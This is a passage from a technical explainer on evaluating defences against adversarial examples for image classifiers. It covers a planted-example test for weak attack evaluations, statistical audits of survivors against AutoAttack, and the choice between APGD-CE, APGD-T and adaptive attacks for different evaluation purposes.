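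They applied the test to 13 published defences with weak evaluations, and 11 of the original attacks failed it. Two of these defences had not yet been broken. For one, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a bug let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. Fixing the bug and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other, a detector of adversarial inputs, had been tested with an attack that ignored the detector. Its robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

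Detectors need an extra version of the test, in which the attack must find an example that the detector *does* flag. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the normal version, because a detector built for the original task may rarely flag anything in the new one.

The test can also help an evaluator choose between single attacks. On Mustafa and colleagues' defence, the original PGD attack left 32.32% accuracy, APGD left 8.16% and FAB left 0.71%. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, the scores of PGD and APGD fell while FAB's stayed perfect. An evaluator could therefore have picked FAB as the best of the three without knowing the defence's true robustness.

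Two weak evaluations still passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had aimed it away from the network's prediction instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test missed this error because the modified classifier is right on every unaltered image, which makes its prediction and the true class the same. For the other evaluation, by Zhang and Wang, the test was too easy. Random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test hard enough.

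With only two classes, the test also can't show whether an attack picks the right target class. On ordinary robust networks, the choice of target accounts for most of the difference between APGD-CE and APGD-T, so APGD-CE could pass the test and still overestimate robust accuracy by several points. APGD-T's loss needs four logits, so an evaluator would have to change the loss to run APGD-T on the new two-class classifier. Models that don't end in a linear layer need their own versions of the test.

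Failing the check also doesn't show how large the error is. Even the improved attack, taken from AutoAttack, scored below 0.95 on Zhang and Xu's defence, but Ma and colleagues' stronger ensemble came within 0.40 points of AutoAttack on every network they tested.

### Auditing a sample of the survivors

If the main question is how far one attack is from AutoAttack, the evaluator can measure the gap on a sample. Suppose a single attack leaves 600 survivors out of 1,000 inputs. The evaluator picks 200 of them at random, runs the full ensemble, and finds that it breaks none. If the ensemble could break a share p of all survivors, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

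$$p = 1-0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$$

Survivors make up 60% of the inputs, so the gap in robust accuracy is at most about 0.9 percentage points. The next table shows how this bound shrinks as the evaluator tests more survivors, if none of them breaks.

| Survivors tested | Bound, share of survivors | Bound, points of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.8 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.9 |
| 360 | 0.8% | 0.5 |
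| 600 | 0.5% | 0.3 |

About 360 survivors are therefore enough to support a half-point tolerance. If the ensemble breaks one of the first 200, the best estimate of the gap is 0.3 points, and the upper bound rises to 1.4 points.

These bounds apply to new inputs of the same kind and assume that the original 1,000 were a random sample. For those 1,000 alone, the bound tightens to 0.7 points because the 200 tested survivors are a third of the 600. Testing all 600 leaves no uncertainty about that run on those inputs, but the gap on new inputs could still be up to 0.3 points.

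The sample of survivors must also be random. Taking the first 200 in the file would bias the sample if the file is sorted by class, and so would taking the 200 on which the network is most confident. The evaluator has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding inputs until the result looks good would make the bound too optimistic. Both attacks must use the same ε and model version.

The audit doesn't count inputs that the single attack broke but AutoAttack would have missed. Counting them could only shrink the gap, so the upper bound still holds. But the audit bounds only the gap to AutoAttack, and the gap to true robustness may be much larger. On the retrained version of *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a single attack could have matched AutoAttack's 61.8% and passed the audit, although adapted attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 10.9%.

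For such a defence, the same method works with an adaptive attack in place of AutoAttack. An adaptive attack may be too slow to run on 600 inputs, but running it on a few can still reveal a large error. If it breaks five of ten randomly chosen survivors, then with 95% confidence it can break at least 22% of all survivors. If 600 of 1,000 inputs survived, the original figure of 60% is at least 13 points too high, with the same confidence.

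### Choosing an attack for the purpose

One run of APGD-CE is usually enough to follow an ordinary adversarially trained model during training. It will overestimate robust accuracy, but the aim is to see whether robustness is rising or falling. In Melis and colleagues' l-infinity tests on three adversarially trained networks, APGD-CE gave a robust accuracy 1.6 to 4.0 points higher than the full ensemble did, depending on the network and the settings. Those networks had finished training, so it is an assumption that the error stays about the same throughout training. Using the same images each time removes some of the noise.

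The main danger is that training teaches the network to resist APGD-CE specifically. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against testing only with the attack used in training, because the network may learn to mask its gradients. Most adversarial training uses PGD with cross-entropy, which is close to APGD-CE. Running APGD-T occasionally on a few hundred images is a sensible precaution. If the difference between the two attacks grows, or robust accuracy suddenly jumps, APGD-CE is no longer a reliable test. The final model needs a stronger test even if neither happens.

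APGD-T is the best-supported single attack for ranking similar models, because it ranked Croce and Hein's conventional CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as AutoAttack. The Probability Margin Attack also matched AutoAttack's order, for 29 leading networks, in far fewer steps. Melis and colleagues recommend running APGD-CE as well as APGD-T, which takes little more computation.

When two models have similar robust accuracy, the number of images can matter more than the attack. Suppose that on 100 of 1,000 images, one model is robust and the other isn't, with each model ahead on about half of the 100. The standard error of the difference in their robust accuracy is then about one percentage point, much larger than APGD-T's usual error. With 10,000 images and the same rate of disagreement, it would be about 0.3 points. If the difference between the models is smaller than the standard error,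 running the other three attacks won't show which is better.

Those results apply only to models that are similar. In Croce and Hein's list of 44 CIFAR-10 defences, Jin and Rinard's network has the highest published robust accuracy, 71.22%, but ranks 42nd under AutoAttack, with 1.35%. Zhang and Xu's network drops from second, with 68.7%, to 37th, with 36.45%. The full ensemble should be run on all the models if only some of them use a new loss, label smoothing or an unusual activation function, or if the evaluation uses a different norm from training. On MNIST, any ranking should include Square Attack.

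For a new kind of defence, neither a standard single attack nor AutoAttack is sufficient. The planted-example test is especially useful here because the evaluator doesn't need to know the defence's weakness in advance. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that designers of unusual defences build their own versions of it. The evaluator also needs to run an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes reading each defence's paper for reasons why it might still fail, then studying its code for further ideas. Two checks from 2019, holding the defence's random choices constant and removing its protective parts, help to find faults in the resulting attack. If the attack still fails on the weakened model, the attack is probably at fault.

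One well-adapted attack may be enough to show that a model's claimed robustness is too high. To support their claim, the designers should also release the code and the trained model so that others can attack it. When Athalye and colleagues examined the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one set out to re-test existing ones.
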